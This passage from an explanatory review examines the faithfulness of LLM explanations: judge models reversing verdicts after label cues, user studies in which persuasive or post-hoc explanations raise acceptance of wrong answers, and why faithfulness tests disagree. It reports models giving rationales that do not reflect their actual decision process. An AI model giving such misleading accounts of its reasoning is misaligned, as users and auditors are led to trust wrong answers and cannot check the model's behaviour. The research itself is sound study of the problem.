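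In one condition, five small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) each judged the summaries with the labels swapped and were then told the true labels. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues then required the models to write notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations from the texts, before choosing a winner. The models could not edit these notes and had to base their scores on them. With this procedure, they changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts.

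The locked notes also led judges to declare far more ties. A tie is a reasonable verdict for paraphrases and may be easier to stand by, but ties are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Judges who considered the same four criteria without locked notes also called most pairs a tie when they saw no labels, yet they changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts after learning the true labels. Even locked notes can be one-sided, because a judge may already favor a summary when it chooses what to quote.

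The evidence about the explanations is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues report a distance of about 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations with and without labels when the verdict stayed the same, and describe this as substantial rewriting. By their formula, a distance of 0.75 requires a cosine similarity of −0.5, which is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. They also define a second measure, the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, and the reported figure may be that share instead. Rewording alone doesn't show that the label influenced the reasons, since small changes to a prompt often change a model's wording.

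They also measured whether explanations resembled a description of the favored label more than one of the other label. The highest score was about 0.43, for Mistral-7B, while an explanation unrelated to either description might score 0.5. With the simplest prompt, true labels shifted verdicts in the expected direction but swapped labels hardly did, which is also puzzling. The study has no confidence intervals. Tapwal and colleagues describe resistance to irrelevant cues as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. The strongest result is that these judges readily abandoned their verdicts and the reasons they had just given.

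### How explanations affect reliance on wrong answers

An unfaithful explanation does the most harm when it persuades someone to accept a wrong answer. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 320 people. Participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time, and some also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

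The explanations led people to follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The effect was small, and accuracy did not change significantly. Marusich and colleagues had expected persuasive explanations to reduce accuracy, but the results did not confirm this. An exploratory analysis did suggest that the explanations made it harder for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

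Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used Indian engineering entrance exam problems that most participants couldn't solve. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each condition had 25 people.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
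|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Explanation in favor of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| R1's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The table only partly supports Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. R1's reasoning did not change how often people accepted wrong answers, and the one-sided explanation raised that rate by only 3.8 points. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so the difference between two percentages has a standard error of about 7 points. The 7.3-point drop with arguments on both sides is promising but also uncertain.

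Participants said that 83% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of R1's own reasoning. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations after R1 had answered, so people felt they understood R1's decision best when they read text from a model that had no part in it. This is a strong reason not to use readers' sense of understanding as a test of faithfulness.

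Explanations can also help people catch mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people answering questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, overcame wrong predictions 47.5% of the time when they saw a language model's explanations, compared with 27.5% when they saw only the predictions. With explanations, they also agreed with correct predictions more often, and their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%.

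The difference may come from what readers can check. An LSAT question contains most of what someone needs to judge an argument about it, so a bad argument can expose a wrong answer. Nobody can verify from a short profile that a student will pass, and most participants in the exam study lacked the skill to check the physics. The studies differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Readers also don't always check when they can. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes research on explanations and reliance as conflicting, and notes that few people look at the evidence behind the sources a model cites.

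### When tests disagree

Using a rationale as evidence about a model requires a faithfulness test, but one explanation can pass one test and fail another. Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts often arise because the tests check different claims. They studied tests of attributions and highlighted words, and wrote each in the same form:

Faith(e; x, s) = A_ω [ ℓ(ω; s) ]

Here e is the explanation, x is the input and s is the model's score for its output. Each ω is a comparison between x and an altered version of it, ℓ measures how well the change in s fits e, and A combines the results, for example by averaging them. A test's designer has to choose the comparisons, ℓ and A.

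Suppose a film review contains both "terrible" and "awful", and either word is enough for the model to classify the review as negative. An explanation that highlights only "terrible" passes a sufficiency test, because the model gives the same answer from that word alone. It fails a comprehensiveness test, because "awful" still produces that answer when "terrible" is removed. Both results are correct, since "terrible" was sufficient for the prediction but not necessary. Whether the explanation is faithful depends on whether the reader takes it to mean that the word was sufficient or that it was necessary.

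Shanklin and colleagues apply this to credit decisions. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing them with Shapley values. In a hypothetical case, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 units to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 units each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4 units, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of credit use contains an error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to look for it.

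The Shapley ranking makes sense if the notice should divide responsibility for the score, but less so if it should help applicants find errors or improve their record. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone is also incomplete. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this method would give neither fault any weight.

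The same approach can help with free-text rationales, though Shanklin and colleagues don't analyze them. An auditor who wants to know whether gender affected a hiring decision needs a test that changes the applicant's gender and checks whether the rationale reports any effect on the decision. Evidence that the stated reasons were sufficient can't make up for a failure on that test, because the rationale may still leave out gender. A developer looking for the cause of an error might care more about whether changing the stated reason changes the label. Even if these tests measure only self-consistency, as Parcalabescu and Frank argue, a failure on the relevant test shows that the rationale is misleading for that purpose.

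Some conflicts between tests are measurement error. Two tests that make the same comparisons to check the same claim should agree, and if they don't, better edits or more samples may resolve the difference. When the tests check different claims, averaging their scores obscures the result of each. The evaluator should choose the test to suit the explanation's use before seeing the results, since a developer could otherwise report whichever test the model passed. Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the test along with the reasons for choosing it, so that others can challenge the choice.
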